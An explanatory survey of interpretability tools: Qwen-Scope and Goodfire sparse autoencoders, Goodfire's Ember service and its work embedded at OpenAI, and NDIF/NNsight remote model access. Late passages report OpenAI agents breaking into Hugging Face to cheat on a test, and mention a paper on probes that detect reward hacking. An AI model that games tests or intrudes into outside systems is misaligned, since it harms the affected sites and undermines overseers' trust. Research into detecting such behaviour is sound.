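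The researcher then gave the algorithm a nonsense task: continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned to do it. A sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. Finding a small circuit that performs a task therefore doesn't prove that the model works that way.

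In another test, a sentence mentioned two people and the model had to choose the pronoun for the first. The algorithm was given only sentences in which the two had different genders. The complete model also got 81% of sentences right when the genders matched, but many of the circuits got almost all of these wrong. They had apparently learned to pick the pronoun for the opposite of the second person's gender.

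The evidence against OpenAI's own circuits is weaker. The researcher set the unused parts to zero instead of their average values, and later suspected that this had made the circuits less faithful. OpenAI had also checked that removing a circuit badly damaged the complete model's performance on the task. Other researchers have since begun interpreting single weights across all of the training text, instead of one task at a time, in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*.

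### Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers models that people use, unlike OpenAI's sparse models, which were built for research. It describes 14 groups of autoencoders for seven models. Each group has a separate autoencoder for the residual stream at every layer of one model.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per token in the residual stream | Features per layer | k | Parameters in one group |
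|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 | 3.8 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 | 19.3 billion |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 | 3.2 billion |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 | 17.2 billion |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 | 53.7 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 | 6.4 billion |
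| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 131,072 | 100 | 25.8 billion |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 | 5.4 billion |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 2,048 | 131,072 | 100 | 21.5 billion |

The last column is calculated from the shapes of the encoder and decoder matrices. For Qwen3-8B, each matrix has 4,096 × 65,536 weights, so the two have 537 million per layer. Across 36 layers, they have 19.3 billion, more than twice as many as the model. At two bytes per weight, this group takes up about 39 gigabytes and the model about 16. All 14 groups together have roughly 253 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Gemma Scope 2.

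Few users need a whole group at once. Qwen stores each layer in its own file. A single layer of the Qwen3-8B group takes up about 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

The two models with "A3B" in their names are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Each has a narrow group with k = 50 and a wide group with k = 100. Because width and k change together, a user can't tell which one causes a difference between the groups.

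The team used TopK and took its auxiliary loss, including the weight of 1/32, from OpenAI's paper. It found almost no dead features by the end of training. It also discarded activations of extreme size, which mostly came from the first token of a text. The team doesn't report reconstruction errors in its account of the training, so users have to measure them themselves.

Six of the seven models are base models, which are trained to predict text but have not had the further training that makes them assistants. Most people use the assistant versions. Qwen says it is reasonable to use the base-model autoencoders on those versions "for most of the situations", but gives no measurement to support this.

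The downloads contain weights and a demonstration program but no descriptions of the features. Outside projects have supplied some of what was missing. Decode Research lists the autoencoders as loadable with its SAELens library, and visitors to Neuronpedia can browse the features but cannot run new text through them.

### Stopping a model from slipping into Chinese

The Qwen team used its features to fix faults in its models, a task where a developer's knowledge of its own product helps most. One fault was unexpected code-switching, in which a model answering in one language writes a few words in another. This is rare, and ordinary fine-tuning does little to prevent it, because training on good answers doesn't teach a model what to avoid.

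Deng and colleagues found the features for a language by comparing each feature's average activation on text in that language with its average on text in other languages. In answers that slipped into Chinese, the Chinese feature's value rose over the tokens before the switch. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect. The Chinese feature therefore seems to be part of the cause.

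The team then added a term to the fine-tuning loss. For each token of text in another language, it computes

penalty = max(0, score of the Chinese feature − its usual average in that language)

If the feature averages −2 on English text and scores 1 on an English token, the penalty is 3. If it scores −3, there is no penalty. The model therefore learns to keep the feature at or below its average, and nobody has to intervene when the model is in use.

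The table shows the share of answers containing an unwanted switch, after fine-tuning on 210,000 examples.

| Model | Switch to | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Russian | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.36% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3-8B | Russian | 0.16% | 0.07% |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.43% | 0.07% |

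The method works well except when the larger model switches to Chinese, which is probably the case that matters most to Qwen. The switching rate fell by only 31% in that case, and by 26% in a second run with 110,000 examples. Two comparison methods, one based on reinforcement learning, both reached 0.70% in the larger run, so the features added little. The team says the method preserves the models' other abilities. Qwen3-8B's changes on standard tests ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 2.4.

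The team also reported a failed attempt to steer a model towards better answers for use in reinforcement learning. Steering could not produce correct reasoning over several steps and risked making the text less fluent. The team had more success steering the model into endless repetition and using the results as examples of what to avoid.

### Writing safety examples for silent features

Another application adds to the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The team ran existing examples through Qwen3-8B and looked for features in layer 30 that seemed relevant to safety but that no example had activated. A language model then used the descriptions of those features to write new requests and suitable answers. The team kept a request only if it activated the intended feature.

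The new examples covered 99.74% of the target features. This is unsurprising given how the team selected the examples, so the behavior of models trained on them is a better test. All the models in this comparison were also trained on the same 50,000 general examples.

| Safety examples used in training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
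| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic without target features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic for target features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With 8,000 examples, the feature-based method came within a percentage point of the accuracy reached with 120,000. This is presumably the source of Alibaba Cloud's claim that the method makes training data about 15 times as efficient. The model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Slightly more harmful requests succeeded than with either of the other sets of 8,000 examples.

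### What the licence allows

Qwen-Scope's terms are more restrictive than Alibaba's "open source" label suggests. Qwen's model card for the wide Qwen3-30B-A3B group lists the licence type as "other" and its name as "qwen", and links to a separate licence file. A warning on the card prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It also bans using them to produce harmful content, including anything that violates "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses permission to use the autoencoders, and the project's owner has the final say on what the rules mean.

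An academic who studies features is probably safe. A company that wants to stop its Qwen-based product from slipping into Chinese is less clearly safe, because it would be changing a model's behaviour for a commercial purpose, even though this is one of the uses the Qwen team promotes. The CC-BY-4.0 licence on Gemma Scope 2 and the Apache licence on OpenAI's sparse model allow commercial use without such a condition.

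### Could anyone else have made them?

The main objection to labs publishing artifacts on their own is that they decide what outsiders can see. OpenAI chose to show GPT-4's features without providing the means to test them, and Qwen chose which models to cover and kept the training text private. A defender can reply that nobody else could have made these artifacts, so the alternative was to have none.

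Only OpenAI could train autoencoders on GPT-4, because outsiders had no access to its activations. But this is a weaker defence of the release than it sounds, because outsiders could not use the GPT-4 autoencoders either. The files they could download were for GPT-2 small, a public model for which an independent researcher, Joseph Bloom, had already published autoencoders covering every layer of the residual stream.

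The reply is only partly true for Qwen, since anyone can download the models and record their activations. Kroonen (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, trained an autoencoder for one layer in about four hours on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Another outsider's autoencoder, *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50*, has the same width and k as one of the Qwen-Scope groups and was trained on about 100 million tokens of web text.

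An outside project, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, provides autoencoders for all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model that Qwen-Scope does not include. Each was trained on 110 million tokens of programming text, about a fifth as many tokens as Qwen used, and the narrow range of text probably makes them less suitable for studying anything other than code. A developer's clearest remaining advantages with an open-weight model are therefore its private training text and the money to cover seven models at once.

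The Qwen3.8 project also uses TopK and OpenAI's auxiliary loss, with the same settings of 512 dead features and a weight of 1/32. OpenAI's published training method has helped outsiders study models that OpenAI did not develop, and may be more useful to them than the GPT-2 autoencoders released with it.

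## Goodfire's Llama autoencoders and its hosted service

Goodfire, a startup founded in 2024, published autoencoders for Meta's Llama models. Like other outsiders, it worked from weights that Meta had released and never saw Meta's training text, but it had money for the computing required. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than one H100 chip can hold, and training an autoencoder means running the model over a large body of text.

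Goodfire's case for having startups publish interpretability tools is that investors will pay for tools on models of this size, and researchers can then use them too. Goodfire intended its $50 million in funding to pay for both research and Ember, its hosted service. By the time it announced the funding in April 2025, anyone could download the Llama autoencoders behind Ember. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* says the company hoped to "accelerate progress in interpretability research" and see others find new uses for the autoencoders.

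### Training on conversations

The method dates from September 2024, when Goodfire put a chat interface online for steering Llama 3 8B. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains how the company trained the autoencoder behind the interface. The team used the older training loss, which penalizes feature strengths and so probably shrank them. It knew about OpenAI's TopK rule but worried that some features in TopK autoencoders were active very often, and investigating this would have delayed the launch.

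Goodfire trained its autoencoders on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text also had interesting features, but these worked less well in a chat application. Goodfire suspects that many features that strongly influence a chat model's behaviour activate on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which web pages don't contain.

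The team also tried mixing chat data with web text. The mixture gave a wider range of features, but more of them were dead or rarely active, and the team found the features less suitable for steering even when their meaning was clear. The team guesses that a feature becomes interpretable early in training and useful for steering only later. With more varied text and the same amount of training, each feature gets fewer examples and may never become useful for steering.

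### The January 2025 release

On 10 January 2025, Goodfire released two autoencoders, each for the residual stream at a single layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 80 |
| Layer covered | 19 | 50 |
| L0 | 91 | 121 |
| Training text | LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M |

Both layers are about three-fifths of the way through their models. Goodfire's users can't follow a concept from layer to layer, as users of Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope can. For the 8B model, researchers also had rival autoencoders, including EleutherAI's. The 70B release was more unusual. A few weeks earlier, in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) had described that model as the most capable openly available one with interpretability tools, as far as they knew.

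An outsider could get the base model from Meta, the autoencoder weights from Goodfire and the conversations from LMSYS. The announcement also offers documentation and example notebooks, but no training code. It says that Goodfire measured how faithfully the autoencoders reconstruct activations, but it reports only the L0.

The feature labels were harder to get. Goodfire's download page for the 70B autoencoder directs readers to Ember for them, so a researcher with only the file had numbered features without labels.

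Goodfire labelled the features of its 2024 autoencoder in the usual way, using a language model, Anthropic's Claude, to write the descriptions. It gave Claude passages with weak activations as well as strong ones, which avoids one fault in OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 neurons. Goodfire also tested whether a label could be used to tell its feature from similar ones. It gave a language model the label and four passages, one that activated the feature and three distractors, and asked it to pick the one that matched. Goodfire reports that the labels distinguished even similar features.

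The labels were less reliable for some of the most influential features. These features often activate on punctuation or special tokens, where the model seems to store information about the text so far. Claude tended to describe the token and not the information stored there.

### Steering Llama into pirate speech

Goodfire steers a model by the method in the toy case with six features. The harder problem is choosing the feature. The 2024 interface suggested candidates by estimating how much each feature had contributed to the token the model had just chosen. For this it used the quantity

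L = (score of the chosen token) − (average score of all tokens)

and calculated how much L would change if a feature became slightly stronger, adding up the effects over all the tokens so far. Subtracting the average removes features that simply raise every score. Suppose there are three possible tokens with scores of 5, 2 and 2, so L = 5 − 3 = 2. A feature that adds 1 to every score leaves L at 6 − 4 = 2 and gets no credit. A feature that adds 1 only to the chosen token raises L to 6 − 3⅓, or about 2.67.

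Some good candidate features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar did little. Goodfire suggests that the model may spread a concept over several layers, so an autoencoder at one layer changes only part of it. The team also found "echo" features, which activate on much the same text as each other. Training does not discourage them, because the penalty is the same for one feature at strength 4 as for two at strength 2. Strengthening one echo usually brought out a behaviour, but suppressing it often meant turning down several.

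For the January release, Goodfire tested steering by strengthening features for behaviours such as pirate speech, melancholy or anxiety while the model responded to greetings, creative writing tasks and factual questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each response from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance to the task. The announcement describes this procedure but gives no scores.

In a more detailed example, McGrath and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while gradually strengthening a pirate-speech feature. Claude rated how coherent and pirate-like each answer was on a scale from 0 to 100.

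| Steering strength | Style | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech | No errors noted |
| 0.6 | Full pirate speech | Mostly right, but the galaxy's size is wrong |
| 1.0 | Full pirate speech | Many wrong, with quantities in nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Still scored highly by the judge | All wrong |

The score rose sharply at about 0.5, where the style changed fully, and stayed high at 1.4. Claude had not been asked to check facts, so an answer could score well even if every fact in it was wrong. McGrath and colleagues point this out and suggest scoring factual accuracy separately, though they expect other problems remain to be found. They do not know why steering damages the model's recall of facts.

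This is one feature and one question, so the exact strengths mean little for other cases. But it shows that a user can't judge a steered model by its style alone. The scoring for the January release had a similar gap, because coherent and relevant answers can still be inaccurate, even on the factual questions.

The best autoencoder for steering may also be a poor choice for other work. McGrath and colleagues found that steering works better with narrower and sparser dictionaries from near the middle of a model. They expected classification, in which features help sort text into categories, to work better with wider dictionaries from early or late layers. Goodfire's two files each cover one layer near the middle, which suits steering.

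### The missing features

Goodfire removed some features before anyone outside the company could use them. *Our approach to safety* lists the removed features as those for harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. According to McGrath and colleagues, Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the 8B autoencoder and 3.5% from the 70B one. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which the autoencoders had learned from the chat data.

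These percentages include dead features, so neither can be used to work out how many features were harmful. The difference between them probably comes mostly from dead features, because both autoencoders were trained on the same conversations and it is hard to see why the smaller model would have nearly nine times the share of harmful features.

Goodfire filtered the downloadable 70B autoencoder as well as the hosted service. It writes on the download page that "toxic features were removed prior to the release of this SAE". The January announcement, which covers both models, does not mention filtering. The 8B file is probably filtered too, since Goodfire released it less than three weeks after reporting the 30% figure.

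Deleting features can increase the measured reconstruction error. If feature 6 is deleted from the toy case without a replacement, the reconstruction changes from (4.36, 4.48, 3, 5) to (4.36, 4.48, 0, 1), and the squared error rises from 0.64 to 25.64. A researcher who ran violent text through a filtered autoencoder could see a similarly large error and conclude that the method had failed to learn the concept, when Goodfire had deleted it.

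Filtering features is easy to defend on a hosted service, because without it a user could amplify a feature for graphic violence and have Goodfire's servers generate the resulting text. Goodfire also filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs.

The same argument is much weaker for an autoencoder that people can download. Someone who wants violent text from Llama can fine-tune the model or train another autoencoder on the same public conversations. McGrath and colleagues did not think that releasing autoencoders for the leading open models of the time would meaningfully increase the risk of biological attacks or mass persuasion, because the models were not capable enough. On that view, the filter mainly kept offensive material out of a file published under Goodfire's name.

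The loss to research is more certain. Studying how Llama detects a dangerous request, or what changes inside it when a user jailbreaks it, requires the kind of features Goodfire removed. The Qwen team's method of writing safety examples for silent features would also be hard to repeat, because it starts with a search for safety-related features.

Goodfire agreed that the unfiltered versions had research uses and let safety researchers request them by email. This helps researchers whose requests succeed, but it lets a company decide who counts as a safety researcher, and others who want to check the results must also apply. For the downloads, publishing the full file with a warning would probably have served research better at little extra risk.

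### Autoencoders for DeepSeek R1 and an image model

Goodfire's next large release was for a much bigger model, DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 has 671 billion parameters and writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from April 2025, presents two autoencoders for R1, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Goodfire called them the first public autoencoders for a true reasoning model, and for any model of this size.

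The R1 release supports the argument for startups better than the Llama releases do. Even at one byte per parameter, R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, and Goodfire had to build its own software to run the model and collect its activations. Goodfire also published the reasoning dataset it had assembled for training. Because few independent researchers could run R1, Goodfire added databases of the passages that most activated each feature, which people could search on an ordinary computer. Like OpenAI's GPT-4 viewer, the databases don't let anyone test a new sentence, but people with enough hardware could download R1 and the autoencoders to do that.

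According to the download page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, Goodfire replaced an incorrect "logic" autoencoder file on 17 April, two days after the announcement. Neither the download page nor the announcement mentions removing harmful features.

R1 also responded unexpectedly to steering. Steering the Llama models usually worked from the first token of the response, but steering R1 failed until the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay," and Goodfire suggests that the model treats this opening almost as part of the prompt.

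The other surprise was that strengthening some features in R1 too much first returned the model to its normal answer, and the text broke down only at still higher strengths. In most models, strengthening a feature for dogs, for example, makes the text more and more about dogs until it becomes incoherent. Goodfire's working hypothesis is that reasoning models learn to detect and correct errors in their own reasoning. If so, suppressing dishonest answers by steering could be harder in such models. The team had not studied the effect systematically, and it released the autoencoders partly so that others could.

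In May 2025 Goodfire released an autoencoder for SDXL-Turbo, an image-generating model with 3.5 billion parameters. Other researchers had already trained autoencoders at several of the model's layers, so Goodfire's main addition was an application called Paint With Ember. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes it as a public website where people made pictures by placing features on a canvas.

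At the layer Goodfire chose, the model represents an image as a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each described by 1,280 numbers. The autoencoder has 10,240 features, and an average of ten are active in each patch. It uses BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that sets the average number of active features but lets a complicated patch have more than a plain one. This avoids a drawback of OpenAI's TopK version, which uses the same number of features for every input.

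Hundreds of features can be active across an image, too many for someone to paint with. Goodfire therefore grouped them with a standard technique called non-negative matrix factorisation. It takes the table of feature strengths, with 256 rows for patches and 10,240 columns for features, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

(256 × 10,240) ≈ (256 × N) × (N × 10,240)

Each of the N groups has a map of where it appears in the image and a mix of features that determines what it looks like. With N = 3, one picture separated into background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field. The user can move the horse by dragging its map to another part of the canvas, or change its appearance by adjusting its mix of features.

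These groups sometimes captured things that no single feature did. Goodfire found no feature for a whole cat's head, but a group of features together produced a cat's head. Painting with only the strongest feature in that group produced a strange creature. In language models too, the feature that activates most strongly on a passage may represent only part of the concept a researcher is looking for.

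### Ember opens and closes

Ember went online in December 2024 with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Users' programs could send it requests to read or change a model's features, and Goodfire described it as the first hosted API for this kind of interpretability. Early users included Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, and the AI safety organisations Apollo Research and Haize Labs.

Goodfire's launch examples showed how it expected people to use the service. A tool called Auto Steer took a short description of a behaviour and found suitable features and strengths. Another example detected signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, and then strengthened the model's refusal feature. Goodfire said this made the model much harder to jailbreak with no loss of performance or speed. A third example classified financial news by sentiment with 75% accuracy, using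 a short series of yes-or-no tests on three features, including "business expansion".

Ember gave researchers without a computing cluster nearly everything the downloads lacked: a running model, the labels and a way to steer. It was also the only part of the release that depended on Goodfire to keep it running.

In February 2026, about 14 months after Ember's launch, Goodfire added a line to its 2024 post on Llama 3: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." Goodfire gave no reason in the note. The autoencoder files were unaffected, and people could also use the 70B autoencoder through Neuronpedia, which hosted it. But notebooks that relied on Ember's API could no longer use it, and the download page for the 70B file still referred users to Ember for the labels.

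Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the problem. In the same month, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million in investment at a $1.25 billion valuation. The company now described its platform as a "model design environment" that it used for its own research and shared with customers. It said it worked "deeply and selectively" with teams that build advanced or high-stakes systems. Its partners included Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, which develops a model of DNA. With another partner, Prima Mente, it had used a model's internals to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

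Goodfire has not given a business reason for the change, but one is easy to imagine. A company that trains its own model has more reason to pay for help understanding it than an academic has to pay for access to Llama. Serving academics also means keeping old models running. The startup argument depends on customers paying for tools that researchers can share, and here customers came to need something other than the shared tool.

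The product that followed is called Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises it to people who train or fine-tune models, with tools for finding faults in a model's internals and an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. Goodfire asks visitors to the page to request access, but Verdantix, a research firm, lists a downloadable version for individual researchers on Apple computers and one that companies can run on their own systems.

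Goodfire has also continued to publish research, including *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). The paper reports an internal signal that appears when a model cheats to get a reward in training, and describes probes (simple classifiers that read activations) for detecting the cheating as it happens. Others can learn a method from a paper like this, but it doesn't replace a service where they could run their own experiments.

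### Working inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let researchers from four outside organisations examine its models and safety work from within the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three are nonprofits or research organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Goodfire is to study what happens inside the models.

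*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for Goodfire. Under these terms, Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment. OpenAI says "the primary audience for their assessments are internal OpenAI researchers", who will use the findings to make OpenAI's models safer. It adds that Goodfire "will also publish learnings and findings as the collaboration progresses".

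OpenAI's description of Goodfire's task does not specify a number of reports or any dates, and it does not mention releasing features, probes or other artifacts. Under Apollo Research's more specific terms, Apollo will publish two reports that include its methods and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

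Mowshowitz welcomes the extra interpretability work but thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's commercial relationship with OpenAI makes it harder to see Goodfire as an independent judge. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, when OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz adds that Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition offer. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, is an investor in Goodfire.

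Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

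Most of these complaints matter less for Goodfire's work than for the others', because a model's activations don't depend on what employees say about them. The agreement lets Goodfire study models that no outsider can download, some still in training. If it finds a fault that OpenAI then fixes, many people could benefit without seeing the evidence. But other researchers will get only what Goodfire writes about the models and won't be able to repeat the experiments.

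### Tracing a fault in Olmo

Goodfire had recently done similar debugging on models that anyone can study. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, develops the Olmo language models and publishes their training data, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire used them to study preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better.

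This stage improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire developed a method that predicts such changes before a full training run and traces them to particular training examples. In some of these examples, the answer marked as better went along with a harmful request and the one marked as worse discouraged it. The team then changed the data to see whether it could undo the damage and keep the improvements. Ai2's account gives no figures for how well this worked.

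The method also showed that preference training had made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Researchers would have been unlikely to test for this change.

Goodfire did not need a special agreement for this work. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, told Ai2 that the team "didn't have to guess" which part of the training had caused an effect, because it could change one part and compare the result with the official checkpoints. Anyone who doubts the explanation can look up the same pairs of answers, remove them and train the model again.

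Researchers can't always use Olmo in place of OpenAI's models. Goodfire recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts Goodfire's autoencoders, while looking for a way to cheat on a test. To find out what was happening inside those agents, researchers need access to the models that ran them, and OpenAI currently decides who gets it.

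## Remote access to model internals through NDIF and NNsight

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers remote use of a running model instead of a file of features. A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops the service and its code library, NNsight, with a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NDIF runs on the Delta computing system at the University of Illinois.

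### The case for sharing a running model

Large models are hard to study even when their weights are publicly available. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model with 530 billion parameters, which needs about a terabyte of GPU memory and must run on several machines. Even a group that owns those machines has to write code to split the model between them, and any group repeating the experiment needs much the same setup. Most of the interpretability papers they surveyed used far weaker models than the best open ones.

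NDIF loads one copy of a model and runs everyone's experiments on it. On an ordinary university cluster, each researcher loads a separate copy. Ten people studying Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would need ten copies of about 810 gigabytes each, and most would sit idle while their users wrote code or looked at results.

Sharing a model also lets users choose their own methods. The publisher of an autoencoder has already chosen the layer, width and training text, and Goodfire also chose which features to remove. Researchers with access to the model can examine any layer and apply methods developed after the service opened, but they have to supply their own features.

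In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), NDIF director David Bau also argues that remote access could let developers keep control of their models. A developer can't recall a model once people have copied its weights. Bau's example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make sexual images of children. If researchers could study a model without holding a copy, its developer could be open about the internals and still update or withdraw it. This argument has little force for the models NDIF hosts now, because anyone can already download them. It matters more for closed models, which Bau hopes will one day be available in the same way.

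### The intervention graph

The paper's central idea is to write an experiment as a graph, separate from the code that runs the model. A server can then run the experiment on a model it has already loaded.

The model's own computation is a graph C = (V, A, E). V contains values, such as activations, and A contains operations, such as the layers that compute them. E contains arrows, which run from each value to the operations that use it and from each operation to the value it produces. The graph has no loops because each operation uses only results that already exist.

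The user's change to the model is a second, smaller graph C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows join it to the first:

getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

The intervention graph contains all of the user's changes. A getter carries a value from the model to one of the user's operations, and a setter carries one of the user's values back to an operation in the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the term "interleaving" for joining the intervention graph to the model's computation graph.

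For example, a toy model might pass a single number through three layers. Layer 1 adds 1, layer 2 multiplies by 3 and layer 3 subtracts 2, so an input of 4 becomes 5, then 15, then 13. If a user wants to double the output of layer 1, a getter takes the 5 to a doubling operation, which produces 10, and a setter delivers the 10 to layer 2 in place of the 5. Layer 2 then outputs 30 and layer 3 outputs 28.

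A change can't run if the user reads the output of layer 2, doubles it and sends it back to layer 2 as input, because layer 2 needs its input before it can produce its output. NNsight rules out such changes by requiring that, for every getter (v, a′) and every setter (v′, a) in a change, no path of arrows leads from a to v or from v′ to a′. In this example, a is layer 2 and v is its output, so a path leads from a to v.

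The condition applies to each change separately. A user can still alter layer 1 and then save the output of layer 3, because saving counts as a separate change and sends nothing back to the model.

NNsight can store the graph in JSON, a common text format, so researchers can keep an exact record of what they did to the model or send it to someone else to run. The record doesn't need to include anything about the machines they used.

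### Turning "truth" into "lie"

The paper demonstrates the library with an experiment on three neurons in the layer 16 MLP of Llama 3.1 8B, counting layers from zero. The last step of the MLP, the down projection, takes all the neuron activations as input, so changing one number in that input changes one neuron's activation.

The prompt is "The truth is the". The experiment sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token. A version of the code for the researcher's own machine looks like this:

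```
llama = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
step = llama.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with llama.trace("The truth is the"):
    step.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = llama.output.save()
```

The first two lines load the model and give the down projection a short name. The indented lines are the experiment. In the square brackets, the colon selects every prompt in the batch (there is only one), −1 selects the last token, and the three numbers select the neurons. The last line saves the model's output, which NNsight would otherwise delete after the run to free memory.

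The output includes a score for every token the model could write next. The researcher picks the highest-scoring token and converts it to text. Setting the three neurons to 10 changes the model's answer from "truth" to "lie".

Run like this, the experiment needs the model's 16 gigabytes of weights and a machine that can hold them. To run it on NDIF, the researcher changes one line:

```
with llama.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
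```

The laptop then needs only a skeleton of the model, which records the shape of each layer but contains no weights. The rest of the code stays the same. NDIF suggests that researchers develop a method locally on a small model and then run the same code on a large one.

In the paper's comparison, the change also takes three lines of code with NNsight, compared with six in PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks. In PyTorch, a researcher would usually write a separate function for the change, attach it to the layer as a "hook", run the model and remove the hook.

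The example shows how to make a change but not how to find the right neurons. Someone with an autoencoder for the model can use one of its features instead. To steer Llama 3.1 8B with a feature, a researcher needs to send NDIF only the feature's direction, a list of 4,096 numbers.

### From the laptop to the server and back

A large model such as Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit on one GPU, so NDIF splits its weights into parts called shards. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, a request travels as follows:

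1. NNsight converts the experiment into an intervention graph, writes it as JSON and sends it to NDIF's web server.
2. The server puts the request in a queue and then passes it to the service that runs the chosen model.
3. The first shard receives the request and sends a copy to each of the others. Every shard now has the whole experiment but only its own slice of the weights.
4. The shards run the model together. If the experiment uses an activation that is spread over several GPUs, NDIF assembles the complete activation, makes the user's change and splits the result up again.
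5. The first shard collects the values that the user chose to save and puts them in storage.
6. The server notifies the laptop that the run is over. NNsight downloads the saved values and puts them into the user's variables, where they behave like the results of a local run.

Downloading data can be the slowest part of using a model remotely. At two bytes per number, the residual stream across all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 262 kilobytes per token. A researcher who saved all of it for a million tokens would have to download about 262 gigabytes. Doing the calculation on the server and saving only the result is much faster.

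NNsight's sessions let a user send an experiment that needs several runs as one request, and values can pass from one run to the next without leaving the server. The paper includes code for training a probe this way on activations from the 405-billion-parameter Llama. The user downloads only the finished probe.

### How users share one model

Users share the same model weights, so one user's changes must not affect the next user's results. NNsight attaches hooks only to the layers an experiment uses and removes them when the run ends, which limits the changes to that run. Users can't access the shared weights directly, and experiments that involve the weights use a copy.

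NDIF also relies on developers' access rules. Before sending a request, a user has to download the model's skeleton from Hugging Face, which provides it only to people the developer has approved.

In the version the team tested, users take turns using the model. The team simulated 1 to 100 people using Llama 3.1 8B at once, each requesting the output of a random layer on a prompt of up to 24 tokens. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, as expected of a queue, and response times became less predictable. The team planned to let several users share a single run by batching their prompts and giving each user access only to their own part of the batch.

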